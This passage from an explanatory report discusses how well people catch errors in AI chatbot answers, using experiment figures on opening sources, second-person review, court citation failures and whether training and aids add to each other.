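The benefit will be much smaller if people open sources but don't recognise what is wrong. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, participants accepted about 73% of the wrong answers that came with sources. If everyone had opened a source and done as well as those who chose to, they would still have accepted 63%. The real figure could be higher, because people who are required to open a source may read it less carefully.

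A stricter rule could require staff to copy the supporting sentence from the source next to each claim. This would be hard to do without reading the source, and a colleague could check the result quickly. The experiments described here didn't test such a rule. It also wouldn't expose omissions, because a contract summary that leaves out a penalty clause has no claim about that clause to check.

People may also check more when someone is watching. In a preliminary study by Kim and colleagues, 16 people used ChatGPT while thinking aloud and opened sources 64% of the time, compared with 26% in the online experiment. The tasks and the tool differed, so observation may not explain the whole gap. Still, the gap is a reason for employers to inspect a sample of checks instead of assuming that staff follow the rule.

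Requiring a second person to check should help most when that person misses different errors from the first. If two people each catch half of the errors independently, together they catch 75%. But if the first person misses the errors that are hardest to recognise, the second will probably miss many of them too. If the second person catches only 20% of what the first missed, together they catch 60%, which is ten percentage points more than one person alone for nearly twice the work.

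Court cases show how a second check can fail, but not how often it succeeds. Sullivan & Cromwell's own review missed false citations that another law firm found. An opponent has a strong reason to look for mistakes, whereas a colleague may assume the author has already checked. In the Louisiana case, a law clerk caught errors in the first draft, but the lawyer filed a revised version without reviewing it. A second check therefore has to cover the final version, and the reviewer should work from the sources, not the author's assurance.

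### Do training and aids add to each other?

None of the studies described here varied both training and aids. All the doctors in the 2026 Lahore trial had received at least ten hours of training, and Kim, Bo and Ghosh and their colleagues did not compare trained with untrained people. The Lahore result suggests that adding aids can improve on training alone, but it does not show that people need training to benefit from the aids.

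Training could make an aid more useful by teaching people what it means. Bo and colleagues suggest that people might interpret highlighting better with more training. A doctor who knows that three models can share a mistake may be less inclined to trust a green light. But an aid that accurately rates answers could make much of a course unnecessary, because people who can see that an answer is doubtful have less need for general lessons about when to be suspicious.

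Researchers could test how training and an aid work together by randomly giving people training, the aid, both or neither. Suppose people caught 40% of errors with neither, 50% with training alone and 55% with the aid alone. If the two gains added up, people with both would catch 65%. A higher figure would mean that each made the other more useful, and a lower one would mean that their benefits overlapped.

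A study testing whether the cues help trained doctors more than untrained ones would have to be large. The estimated effect for the 72 trained doctors in Lahore has a margin of error of about 6 points either way. If researchers ran the same trial with 72 untrained doctors, the difference between the two effects would have a margin of about 9 points. Even if the cues raised trained doctors' scores by 7.6 points and did nothing for untrained ones, the difference would probably not be statistically significant.

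An employer can build aids such as source links or ratings into a tool, so they reach even people who would have clicked through a training video. But if the aid is a compulsory question, people may learn to click through that too. The experiments by Kim, Bo and Ghosh and their colleagues lasted about an hour at most, so they can't show whether an aid still works after months of daily use.
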